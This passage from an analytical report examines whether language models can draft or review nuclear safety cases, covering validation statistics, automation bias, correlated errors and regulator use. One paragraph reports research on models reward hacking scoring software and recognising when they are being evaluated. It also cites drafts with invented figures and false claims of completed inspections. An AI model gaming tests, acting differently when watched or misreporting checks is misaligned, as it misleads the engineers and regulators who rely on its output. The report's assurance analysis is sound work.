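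Haddon-Cave's own principles support this. He wanted safety cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, and a language model can help to shorten a sentence or explain a term. But simplifying can remove a condition that matters. For example, "pump A may stay in service if the crew tests it every two weeks" could become "pump A may stay in service". Guerra and Khlaaf cite research showing that models tend to overgeneralise in this way when they summarise scientific papers. The operators who will use a summary should compare it with the original before the plant adopts it.

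### Which parts of a safety case each argument fits

The two sides tend to be thinking of different parts of the safety case. In the table, "for drafting by AI" means that engineers lose little understanding if software writes the text, as long as someone checks it against its sources.

| Part of the safety case | What the author needs | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Plant description, references, tables of test results | Facts already on record | For drafting by AI, once someone has checked the records against the real plant |
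| The same analysis in another template for the same regulator | Care that limits and conditions keep their meaning | For drafting by AI |
| List of hazards and faults | Knowledge of the plant as built, and imagination | Against; AI can suggest additions after engineers have made their own list |
| Assumptions behind the calculations | A view of what is physically happening | Against |
| Argument that no further precautions are reasonable | Weighing of risk, cost and alternatives | Against |
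| Operating limits and instructions | Choice of the limit, then clear wording | Against for the choice, for drafting by AI for the wording |
| Overall summary | An explanation of why the plant is safe | Against; the managers who sign it should write it |

The summary is short enough for busy people to write themselves, even though condensing existing material looks like an obvious job for a language model. If a manager can't explain in five pages why the plant is safe, it is useful for them to discover that before signing.

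A ban on generative AI would apply to every row of the table, including those where it would do little to protect understanding. It would also still allow a list of hazards that consultants wrote and nobody at the plant read. An inspector could get closer to what Guerra and Khlaaf want by putting the document aside and asking the licensee's engineers why pump A may stay in service, what they assumed about wear, and which finding would make them stop the pump. This would take longer than asking whether they used AI, and the inspector would need to know the plant well enough to judge the answers.

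## Validation: what would show that the output is right

An inspector can question the engineers about pump A to find out what they understand, but if software did part of the evaluation, the inspector also needs a reason to believe its output. Verification means checking that a tool or an output meets its specification. Validation means showing that a tool's outputs are accurate enough about the real world for a stated use. A program that correctly extends a straight line through pump A's readings would pass verification but fail validation for a pump with a growing crack.

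A licensee can collect this evidence by qualifying the tool or by verifying every output before anyone acts on it. Qualifying the tool means testing it thoroughly for a stated use and then relying on its outputs without checking each one.

Suppose qualifying a forecasting tool takes 400 hours and checking one forecast by hand takes one hour. A plant that makes 100 forecasts a year would make up the 400 hours in four years, and a fleet that makes 4,000 would do so in about five weeks. But qualification can replace hand checks only if tests on past cases are good evidence about the next case. Engineers know how to establish this for ordinary software, but most of their methods work badly for language models.

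### How engineers qualify a physics code

Some computer codes calculate how hot a reactor's fuel gets after a pipe breaks. Engineers can't test such a code by breaking a pipe in a working reactor, so they run it on problems whose exact answers they know, which tests the arithmetic, and compare its predictions with experiments. These experiments often use scaled-down loops with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

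Comparing the code's predictions with experiments shows engineers how large its error is and the conditions in which they can use it. For example, its predicted temperatures might be within 40°C of the measurements in every experiment at pressures from 1 to 16 megapascals. An analyst then adds 40°C to each result, and has to produce new evidence before using the code at 18 megapascals. The engineers also freeze the version of the code, a practice known as configuration control. Anyone who changes the program has to work out what the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests.

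A few dozen experiments can support thousands of calculations because the code's equations describe physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that also hold between the test points. If the code is right at 5 and 7 megapascals, it is probably nearly right at 6.

Plants also need records of how the software was made. Lee (2025) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* that American quality assurance rules require a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of a system's logic. British practice for computer-based safety systems, such as the software that shuts a reactor down, has two parts. "Production excellence" means showing that the developers did every stage well, from the specification to the finished system. "Independent confidence-building measures" are a separate and thorough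 assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose.

A licensee probably need not meet this standard in full for a program that drafts documents, because such a program is not a safety system. The licensee would still want to know how the developers prevented errors and what independent testers found.

### Where language models break the pattern

ONR commissioned two studies of AI assurance from Adelard, a London consultancy, and published them in April 2026. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of assuring AI to the lack of a complete specification, which would give the right behaviour for every possible input. If engineers could write one, they could probably program the system in the ordinary way, without AI. They use AI for tasks they can't fully specify, and the training data serves as the specification.

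A licensee can fully specify a task such as "Extend the line through the last two readings", but not "Assess whether pump A may stay in service", because nobody can list the right answer for every pump, history and set of missing records. It can still specify parts of the second task, for example that every number in a draft must appear in a source document. That rule would have caught the invented leak rate of 10,500 in the Idaho chapter, but not a draft that gives a safety limit as the top of the operating range, because the number itself does appear in the source.

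The lack of a specification weakens production excellence. In ordinary development, reviewers compare the design with the specification and the program with the design, and each comparison can expose mistakes from the stage before. A trained model contains millions or billions of numbers, and no design document explains why any of them has the value it does. Adelard adds that good practice in AI development is still unsettled and may be out of date soon after anyone writes it down. A plant that buys a language model has even less to examine, because the supplier may keep the training data secret. ONR warns that intellectual property disputes can arise when licensees ask suppliers for evidence.

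Independent assessment is also weaker. Analysts can prove that the program running the model won't crash, but that proof is not evidence that the model's output is true. To check the output, they can only use black-box testing, in which they supply inputs and examine the outputs.

Testers of ordinary software concentrate on the edges. A program that compares pump A's flow with the limit of 100 litres a second needs tests at 99, 100 and 101, and anyone who reads its one line of logic can see that it will also handle 150. AI models can fail far from any obvious edge, according to Adelard, so correct answers at two points are weak evidence about the points between them. Mapes and colleagues saw this problem at Farley, where slightly rewording a question could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

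Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different drafts. If one draft in 20 leaves out the condition that the crew must test pump A every two weeks, checking a single draft has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Reducing the randomness makes the drafts more repeatable, but rewording the request may still change the draft.

Some researchers hope to restore traceability by looking inside the model. Lee trained a small Google model further on documents about boiling water reactors, then identified six artificial neurons (units that each calculate one number) whose activity had changed a lot. The training raised the model's score for matching reference answers from 0.027 to 0.150. Switching off all six neurons lowered the score to 0.139, so about nine tenths of the improvement remained. The score measures similarity of wording, and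 Lee acknowledges that it does not capture factual accuracy. The method is still far from being able to show an engineer why a model recommended keeping a pump in service.

Supporters of AI can object that nobody has a complete specification for an engineer either. Plants rely on people after exams, supervised work and years of experience, none of which covers every case. This is a fair argument against demanding a complete specification for AI. But an exam is weaker evidence for a language model than for a person. People who can answer the questions can usually do related things as well, while models are less consistent across related tasks. A person who wrote a good account of a steam-line break would be unlikely to think that its abbreviation meant "Minor Stationary Leak", as one model did in the Farley work.

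### How many tests are enough

Testing can still be informative without a specification if experts can recognise a right answer. The developers of the weld-inspection system want to show with 95% confidence that it detects 90% of actionable defects. ONR describes this as the current industry standard.

Suppose the system detects only 90% of defects. Its chance of finding 29 in a row is 0.9 to the 29th power, or 4.7%, and a worse system's chance is even smaller. So if the system finds 29 out of 29, the developers can say with 95% confidence that it detects more than 90% of defects, meaning that a system at or below 90% would get this result less than 5% of the time. With 28 images the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high. If the system misses one defect, the developers need 46 images in all, and if it misses two, they need 61.

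This is a small test, and a good system can easily fail it. A system that detects 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. Developers may be tempted to adjust a failed system and try again, but they have to count the failed attempts. If they try five versions that each detect exactly 90% of defects, with fresh images each time, there is a 21% chance that at least one will pass by luck.

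The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the acceptable failure rate, so it grows quickly as that rate falls. The last column assumes one engineer spends half an hour grading each output, which is quick for a drafted evaluation.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Grading time for one engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 | 2 days |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | 4 weeks |
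| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | Nearly 10 months |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 8 years |

A single failure in the second row would raise the number of tests needed from 299 to 473. The grading time matters because software can't reliably judge a page of safety argument, although it can mark a multiple-choice exam. Adelard expects a person to review each of a language model's test outputs, and doubts that this is practical on a large scale.

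Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot practically demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours, a typical target for aircraft controls. Testing one copy for long enough to confirm that rate would take more than 100,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, calculates that if nothing else is known about a piece of software, 1,000 hours without a failure gives it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

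So the rest of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how the developers built the software, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that this evidence was limited too. There is little such evidence for language models, so confidence in them has to come almost entirely from test results.

A drafting tool doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. At a plant that writes 500 equipment evaluations a year, a tool that fails on 1 in 100 would produce about five bad ones a year, and other checks might catch them. A licensee could also argue that the tool only has to be better than its engineers, but that is harder to test than a fixed failure rate. If engineers make a serious error in 5% of evaluations and the tool does so in 3%, the plant would need about 1,500 evaluations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

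### What the arithmetic assumes

These numbers are reliable only if the test cases represent real use and are independent of one another, and if the system behaves in use as it did under test.

**Representative cases.** Suppose the 29 weld images show 27 gas pores, which are easy to see, and two places where the metal has not fused. A system that finds every pore but only half of fusion defects has a 25% chance of a perfect score. To claim 90% detection for each of three defect types, the developers would need at least 29 images of each. Real defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so ONR suggests considering artificial images or images from other applications. The developers would then have to show that these look enough like images of defects in the real welds.

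A more basic flaw in the test planned for the weld models is that it contains only defects, so it cannot show how often the models raise false alarms. A program that labels every film defective would find 29 out of 29. Radiographers would discover the false alarms only later, when they had to look at the films.

Splitting one collection of images into a training half and a test half doesn't make either half representative. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-rays because most of the patients with the disease came from that hospital. Something similar could happen with welds if most of the defective ones came from one workshop whose films carried a distinctive label. The model could score perfectly on the test half, which has the same labels, and then miss defects in welds from every other workshop.

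If a tester bases 299 questions about pumps on one manual, the model may get them all right because it handles that manual well. That result would be weak evidence of how well it handles other manuals. Ten versions of the same question also provide less evidence than ten different questions. The number of independent cases could be closer to the number of manuals than to the number of questions, and any claim based on the test would be correspondingly weaker.

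Validation would need to show that the AI performs as well in use as it did in the test, because the plant may change afterwards. For example, as a scanner ages or a supplier changes the film, the images gradually come to differ from those in the test. Accidents are a more serious case, because records of normal running contain few examples of failed sensors or rapid pressure changes. An AI that performs well on a plant's ordinary data may therefore perform worst in an accident, when people most need it.

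A language model may also act differently when it is being tested. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how some models got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring software instead of doing the task. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and ordinary ones. The best model, if shown one of each, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

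Neither piece of work involved nuclear documents, and both tested models that are now old. They show that testers can't assume a drafting tool will be as careful in use as it was in a test, though they don't show that it would be less careful. A weld classifier is less of a worry, because it only turns an image into a label and its training wouldn't have rewarded it for exploiting a scoring system.

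A plant can reduce the risk by making the test look like ordinary work. It could mix old evaluations with known answers into current jobs, leaving them as untidy as engineers found them. This would also expose another problem. Test questions tend to be clear and complete, while an engineer in a hurry may paste in half a maintenance record.

### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested. If the Idaho laboratory had spent the winter qualifying its drafting tool, it would have had to start again after 31 March 2026, when its cloud service was due to retire GPT-4o.

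GPT-4o was 22 months old when its supplier withdrew it. Five engineers would need about 19 months of grading to show that a drafting tool fails less than once in 10,000 times, so they would finish around the time the model was withdrawn.

Engineers can often show that a correction to ordinary software affects only one part of the program, and test that part. Adelard argues that this is infeasible for all but the simplest AI models. New training can alter the output for any input, including inputs the developers didn't intend to affect, and even a change in the order of the training data can produce a significantly different model. Any change to the training is therefore likely to require complete revalidation.

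ONR is more relaxed, at least about the narrow systems in its sandbox. It says that not every change needs full revalidation, and wants licensees to set up a way to judge which changes do. This seems reasonable for a new computer screen or a faster processor. It is harder to apply to a retrained model because, according to Adelard, nobody can judge the impact of retraining in advance.

Changes outside the model can also alter the output. In the Idaho tests, the same model and documents produced different content when the team changed the relevance threshold for the search. A licensee would have to freeze the instructions, search software, settings and document collection as well, and record all of them with each output. If a plant adds a new pump manual to the collection, some retrieved passages will change, and the answers that depend on them may change too.

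Plants can avoid forced replacement by running a freely available model on their own computers, as Hwang and colleagues did with Gemma, because they can then keep the same version for as long as they like. But a plant that does this may be using a 2026 model in 2031, long after better ones have appeared, and the evidence would still need updating when the plant or its records changed.

Staying with the old model is not obviously the cautious choice, because a new one probably makes fewer mistakes overall. But the plant has no evidence about the mistakes the new model makes on the plant's own documents. A sensible compromise is to keep the test cases and their reference answers, run both models on them, and have engineers grade only the outputs that differ in substance. Software can compare the numbers, but a person still has to decide whether two differently worded arguments mean the same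 thing, so this saves less work for advice than for data.

### Designing around an unproven component

Adelard concludes that developers can't currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. ONR summarises the two studies as showing that research has not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. These are expert analyses, not experiments on particular systems, and someone may yet find a method, but progress has been slow. Adelard's earlier study, ONR's *The impact of AI/ML on nuclear regulation* (2021), described methods of validation as still under development. Five years later, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) places the British industry early in the first of three phases. General-purpose AI tools become justifiable only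 in the third phase, which is three to ten years away.

Neither study concludes that plants should avoid AI. Adelard proposes justifying the whole system and assuming that the AI part will sometimes fail. A licensee can argue that the failure does no harm, that something else will catch it, or that the AI removes a larger risk than it adds.

The simplest way to make failure harmless is to limit the output, as in the earlier example of an AI that may adjust a reactor's power only between 60 and 100%. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within such limits, so the licensee must also show that the AI does the job better than an ordinary controller. Limiting the output helps little with advice on pump A, because the possible answers are "operable" and "inoperable", and either can be wrong.

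Other designs use conventional software to monitor the AI. Some monitors check that the inputs fall within the tested range, and others check that the outputs are physically plausible. For pump A, a monitor could reject a forecast that the flow will rise without a repair. But it could not easily recognise a kind of maintenance record that was new to the model, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs.

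Some AI systems give a confidence score with each output, and an engineer might want to check only the outputs with low scores. Adelard warns against treating these scores as probabilities. If a model labels a film "95% sound", the plant can't assume that 95 out of 100 such films are sound unless someone has tested that separately, and the result may differ for other images.

In the most promising design, an AI proposes options and a qualified tool checks them. For example, reactor engineers have to arrange new and partly used fuel in the core so that no part runs too hot. Suppose an AI suggests 1,000 arrangements and a qualified physics code rejects 990. The 99% failure rate does no harm, because the engineers can use the best of the remaining ten. They need to validate the code and the limits it applies, but not the AI.

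Engineers can validate an AI system's answer by checking it when that is easier than finding the answer themselves. A list of hazards is hard to validate this way because engineers can check that each listed hazard is real but have no qualified tool for finding the ones it omits.

Adelard therefore grades the risk by whether anyone would detect a failure, as well as by its effect on safety.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
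|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure is detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failure is undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

The grid leaves out how often failures happen because Adelard thinks an AI system's failure rate may be too hard to determine. The grid is meant for plant control and instrumentation, but it also helps with documents. In a draft, for example, a pump flow of a million litres a second is a detectable error, but a false statement that someone inspected the pump's shaft for cracks may go unnoticed until the shaft breaks.

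Adelard lists chat assistants that analyse or generate safety documents as a possible example of the lowest-risk group. That grading looks too low for anything like the Farley drafts, which contained false claims about completed checks. Adelard itself warns that AI output in design work could have significant effects if nobody checks it, and that even an advisory system could be high-risk if it misled operators about critical decisions. A document assistant belongs in the lowest group only if the checks on its output are good, so the grading can't replace evidence about those checks.

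### A narrow surrogate

Some AI tools can be qualified in much the same way as a physics code. The best candidates are surrogates, which are fast approximations of a slower program. To allow for uncertainty, engineers run an accident code many times with slightly different inputs. If they choose the inputs at random and do 59 runs, they can be 95% confident that the highest temperature they get exceeds at least 95% of the temperatures the code could produce, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 5%. At ten hours a run, one accident takes 590 hours of computing, while a surrogate could do the same job in seconds.

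In an invented example, engineers want a surrogate that predicts the peak fuel temperature after a pipe break from four numbers: the size of the break, the reactor's power, the starting pressure and the delay before the pumps start. They set a range for each number, run the full code on 500 combinations and train a small neural network on the results.

They then choose 299 new combinations at random from the same ranges, run the full code on them, and compare its results with the surrogate's. The largest difference is 12°C. By the same arithmetic as before, they can be 95% confident that the surrogate will differ from the code by more than 12°C in less than 1% of cases chosen this way. The comparison takes 2,990 hours of computing, or a little over four days on 30 machines, and requires no grading by hand.

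The surrogate's error adds to the code's own. If the code can be wrong by 40°C and the surrogate by another 12°C, the engineers add 52°C to each surrogate result. With a limit of 1,200°C, a prediction of 1,100°C becomes 1,152°C and passes. A prediction of 1,170°C becomes 1,222°C, so they run the full code for that case. A simple program rejects any input outside the four ranges.

This deals with most of the problems that language models raise. For every input, the full code supplies the answer the surrogate should give. The engineers can generate as many test cases as they have time to run, and they choose how to spread them over the range. The surrogate gives the same output for the same input, and nobody replaces it without the plant's agreement. When the engineers retrain it, they can repeat the whole test in under a week.

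The 1% of cases where the surrogate has larger errors may all lie together, perhaps where a slightly longer pump delay lets the fuel boil dry and the temperature jumps. Engineers have to look for this kind of cliff edge when they prepare a safety case, so they should test much more densely around it. If the physics code leaves out something that happens in a real accident, even a surrogate that matches the code perfectly will leave it out too.

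The surrogate's advantage comes mainly from its task, which is to answer a single question that has a reference answer. ONR similarly finds narrow machine learning easier to validate, because a person can compare each result with the image it came from. Licensees can also give language models narrower tasks. For example, "What leak rate does this document allow?" has one right answer, so a plant could test a model on 299 such questions, and a program could compare each later answer with the page it cites.

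Some statements in a drafted evaluation of pump A take more work to check than others. If it states that an inspection found no cracks in the shaft, a program can confirm that an inspection report exists and has the right pump number and date. An engineer still has to read the report to find out whether the inspectors looked at the part of the shaft where a crack would start.

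## Review: can people or other machines catch the errors

Almost everyone who proposes AI for nuclear safety work relies on an expert to check its output. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, told a symposium in March 2026 that agency staff are "always validating, always looking at the outputs", according to FedScoop. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that people still perform the final validation with the model his laboratory helped Atomic Canyon train.

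Expert review protects the plant only if the expert notices the errors. An engineer may read the draft evaluation of pump A closely, find it sensible, and still approve a statement about a crack inspection that never happened. Researchers in aviation and medicine have measured how often people miss a machine's mistakes, and their results are not reassuring.

### Trust and automation bias

Trust in a tool is well calibrated when it matches how often the tool is right at a given task. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe how people rely too much on a machine when their trust exceeds its abilities, and neglect a useful one when they trust it too little.

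A single level of trust in an AI system may be wrong for every task it does. Suppose a drafting tool copies test results correctly 99% of the time, but only 80% of its statements that someone made a check are true. An engineer who expects it to be right 95% of the time on both tasks will spend too much time reviewing the test results and too little reviewing the statements about checks. Experience may not correct her expectation, because she will count every error she misses as a correct answer.

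Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, without adequate checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges were accurate and contradicted it.

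Professionals do better than students in some studies, but wrong AI advice can still mislead them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on every case, and the other half received deliberately wrong advice on three of the six. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the wrong advice caused the whole gap, it lowered scores on those three cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

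The study closest to the weld-inspection proposal is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded breast X-rays alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time; experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

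Research on nuclear control rooms is more encouraging. Laboratory studies had suggested that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic plant simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Operators train for years and work in crews whose members check one another, which may explain the difference. But the automation in the study ran control-room tasks and didn't write arguments for operators to approve.

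### What carries over to documents

People who review a safety document have advantages that the students and doctors lacked. They usually have days instead of minutes, they can open the sources, and several of them may read the same text. A nuclear licensee can fairly argue that the percentages above overstate how often its engineers would be misled.

Other differences make document review harder. The students had a gauge in front of them that showed the right value. An engineer who reads that the maintenance team found no cracks in pump A has to look for the inspection report to check. If the report doesn't exist, confirming that takes longer than finding a report that does.

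The experiments also contained far more wrong advice than a good AI system would give, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

If the same thing happens with text, better models will make reviewers less effective. Suppose a new model reduces the errors in a draft chapter from 50 to 10, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% because there is so little to find. The approved chapter then contains three errors instead of five, a 40% reduction, although errors in the draft fell by 80%.

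The closest evidence on reviewing documents comes from software engineering, where colleagues routinely read one another's specifications and code. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that such reviews catch about 60% of defects. A licensee that assumes its reviewers catch 90% of the errors in an AI draft should have some evidence for that figure.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

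The usual way to catch errors that one reviewer misses is to add a second reviewer. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and the first reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving 10. If the second reviewer also catches 90%, and the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, one error remains.

Now suppose the second reviewer cannot detect a fifth of the errors the first one missed, for the same reason the first missed them. For example, both might have worked from drawings that leave out the bypass around pump A's flow meter. The second reviewer will then miss two of the 10 errors. They catch 90% of the other eight, which leaves 0.8, so on average 2.8 errors remain.

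| Who checks after the first reviewer | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| One reviewer who catches 90%, independently | 1 |
| One reviewer who catches 90% but shares the blind spot | 2.8 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 90% but share the blind spot | 2.1 |
| One reviewer who catches only 75%, independently | 2.5 |

Adding reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the total below two. A less thorough reviewer who uses different sources does better than a thorough one who shares the blind spot.

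Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure and plan for it in equipment. They often describe it with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backup. In the earlier example of two emergency pumps, only about one in eleven failures had a shared cause, but those failures accounted for nearly all the risk. The one-fifth figure in the reviewing example is invented. To measure the real figure, a licensee would have to give the same flawed drafts to several reviewers and count the errors they all missed.

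People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a missile-warning program from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. In 1,255 of those cases, at least two programs failed, far more often than chance would produce, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

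Language models have more in common than those programmers did. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and often train one model on another's output. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A licensee that has one leading model check another's draft may therefore get much less protection than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

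Two quite different models will also make the same mistakes if they work from the same passages. A second model would probably have accepted Mandelli and colleagues' error about the reactor's fuel, because the retrieved guidance supported it.

A human reviewer can also miss the software's errors if she relies on the software to check its own work. An engineer who is short of time may ask it to summarise 40 maintenance reports and then check its draft against the summary. If the software overlooked a report when it wrote the draft, it may well leave the same report out of the summary. The two would then agree, and she could find the missing report only by opening the original files.

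### Language models that review safety cases

Machine review can still help, partly because human review of long safety arguments is often poor. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers first have to extract the argument from all this material, a task specialists call "industrial archaeology". Some give up and comment mainly on the presentation. Reviewers also tend to know the system less well than its developers, who may not realise how much they have left unexplained.

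Yu and colleagues turned established criteria for a good review into formal rules and used them to write instructions for four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed assurance cases (a category of arguments that includes safety cases) from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they sometimes hallucinated, and some of their comments were too generic to help the cases' writers much. The researchers concluded that people still need to refine the reviews.

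All four models are now old, and their successors would probably write better reviews. The scoring is a bigger limitation for nuclear purposes, because Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can do well on all three and still miss the one flaw that matters. A licensee would want to know what share of the serious flaws a model finds and how many false alarms its engineers would have to work through. The study also included no nuclear cases.

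Models may be better suited to the narrower job of proposing challenges to a safety argument. The notation engineers use to draw these arguments has a symbol for a "challenge", a claim that disputes part of the argument. A challenge can contradict a conclusion, such as a new test in which pump A delivers only 99 litres a second, or only weaken the reasoning behind it, such as evidence that the pump is cracked and not merely worn. A model can propose 20 challenges in a minute, and an engineer can quickly dismiss the silly ones. But she may assume the list is complete and stop thinking of her own.

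According to Nuclear News, one of the next steps for the Department of Energy and its partners is a dedicated review tool to document and resolve discrepancies. It would check the work of the tool that drafted a licence chapter in a day. If the review tool uses the same model and documents as the drafting tool, it will be good at finding contradictions between pages but much worse at finding mistakes that both tools make.

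### AI inside the regulator

After a licensee's reviewers have checked an application, the regulator examines it too, and it now also uses language models. The NRC began using its own assistant, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model and answers from the agency's documents. In January 2026, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed four uses, two of them in operation, and stated that AI does not replace professional judgment or legal interpretation. It also gave staff attrition as a reason for having the tool, which can preserve some of what departing experts knew.

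*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a set of slides by Nakanishi, who heads an NRC licensing branch, covers the NRC's reviews of plants that ask to run at higher power. Each review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches, and the NRC wants to finish it in under 12 months. The NRC uses a "graded" approach, giving some sections more attention than others. One prompt in the slides instructs SimplifAI to put each technical section of an application into bin 1, 2 or 3 and to explain the choice using the NRC's criteria.

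Nakanishi describes this as assistance and insists on keeping a person in the loop. It counts as sorting on the earlier scale of delegation, and it has the same weakness as the weld-inspection design. If the software sends a difficult section for light review, the people who could spot the mistake may never study that section.

Nakanishi's uses for technical reviewers also include comparing an application with precedents. This could help a great deal in finding oddities, but it would be a poor check on an application that a language model drafted from those same precedents. For example, the paragraph that a small model copied in the Farley experiment would closely match the earlier requests.

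In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Three months earlier, Sall had told FedScoop that most of the agency's uses of AI were still pilots. Both statements can be true, because a pilot can save time on the reviews it covers. But the size of AI's contribution depends on what the NRC measured. The months saved could refer to the time between application and decision, staff working time, or time compared with the schedule.

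The NRC was making other changes at the same time. According to its account of its licensing efficiencies, its staff draft safety evaluations early in the review, and it cuts its estimates of the length and cost of reviews by at least 15%. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credited the agency with shortening reviews without making them less diligent. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, cite process improvements without AI that had cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% for changes to operating reactors' licences. AI could therefore account for much of the time saved in a 2026 review, or almost none of it. The NRC could measure AI's effect by assigning similar applications to teams with and without SimplifAI, under the same management and deadline.

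Such a trial should also count the errors each team missed. In September 2026 the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she wanted inspectors to spend less time on administration and reviewers to find relevant information faster, without any loss of quality or independence. She also wants staff to learn to validate and challenge the software's output, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The NRC can measure the time saved within months, but without a deliberate test it may not find out for years that its reviewers have begun to miss more errors.

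The pressure on the NRC makes this test more urgent. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, gives the agency 18 months to reach final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the agency and the industry would need a lot of help to meet such deadlines, and that AI would be a key part of it. His company sells such AI, but he is probably right about the workload.

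Meanwhile, the NRC is shrinking. Senator Ed Markey said that one in ten of its employees had left in about 18 months, at a hearing covered in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). Its 2027 budget request would pay for 2,606 full-time-equivalent staff, 7% fewer than the year before. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell's warning to Congress that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In the mammography study, experienced readers were more than twice as likely as beginners to read a film correctly despite wrong advice. An agency that loses its experts while it adopts AI therefore loses some of its best protection against the AI's mistakes.

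The NRC plans to go further in 2026, according to one of its presentations. This includes using AI in acceptance reviews, which decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. The NRC also plans to pilot AI agents, software that carries out a series of steps without a person prompting each one.

In Britain, ONR's sandbox trials examine how the regulator should assess AI that licensees want to use. They don't measure whether ONR's inspectors find more or fewer problems with a language model's help. That would be worth testing, because ONR samples safety cases instead of reading all of them. A model could search the unsampled parts for contradictions and point an inspector to them. But if the model chose the whole sample, the regulator would share its blind spots, and licensees might learn what kind of writing it overlooks. An inspector could avoid this by choosing part of every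 sample without the model.

### Agents that question each other

Dave and colleagues, at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories, propose that the applicant's and the regulator's AI agents go well beyond assisting their own side and exchange questions and answers directly. At present, an NRC reviewer who wants more information usually sends a formal request, and each round takes 60 to 90 days. The review of NuScale's small reactor design generated more than 4,000 such questions. The researchers argue that many of them need only a fact that the applicant could look up.

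In their scheme, each organisation keeps its own files private, and every message between the two goes into a shared log that nobody can alter. Any technical claim that counts officially needs a chain of citations back to a source. An authorised person can watch the exchange and step in at any point. Issuing a formal request, submitting an application or releasing the regulator's safety evaluation requires a named person's signature.

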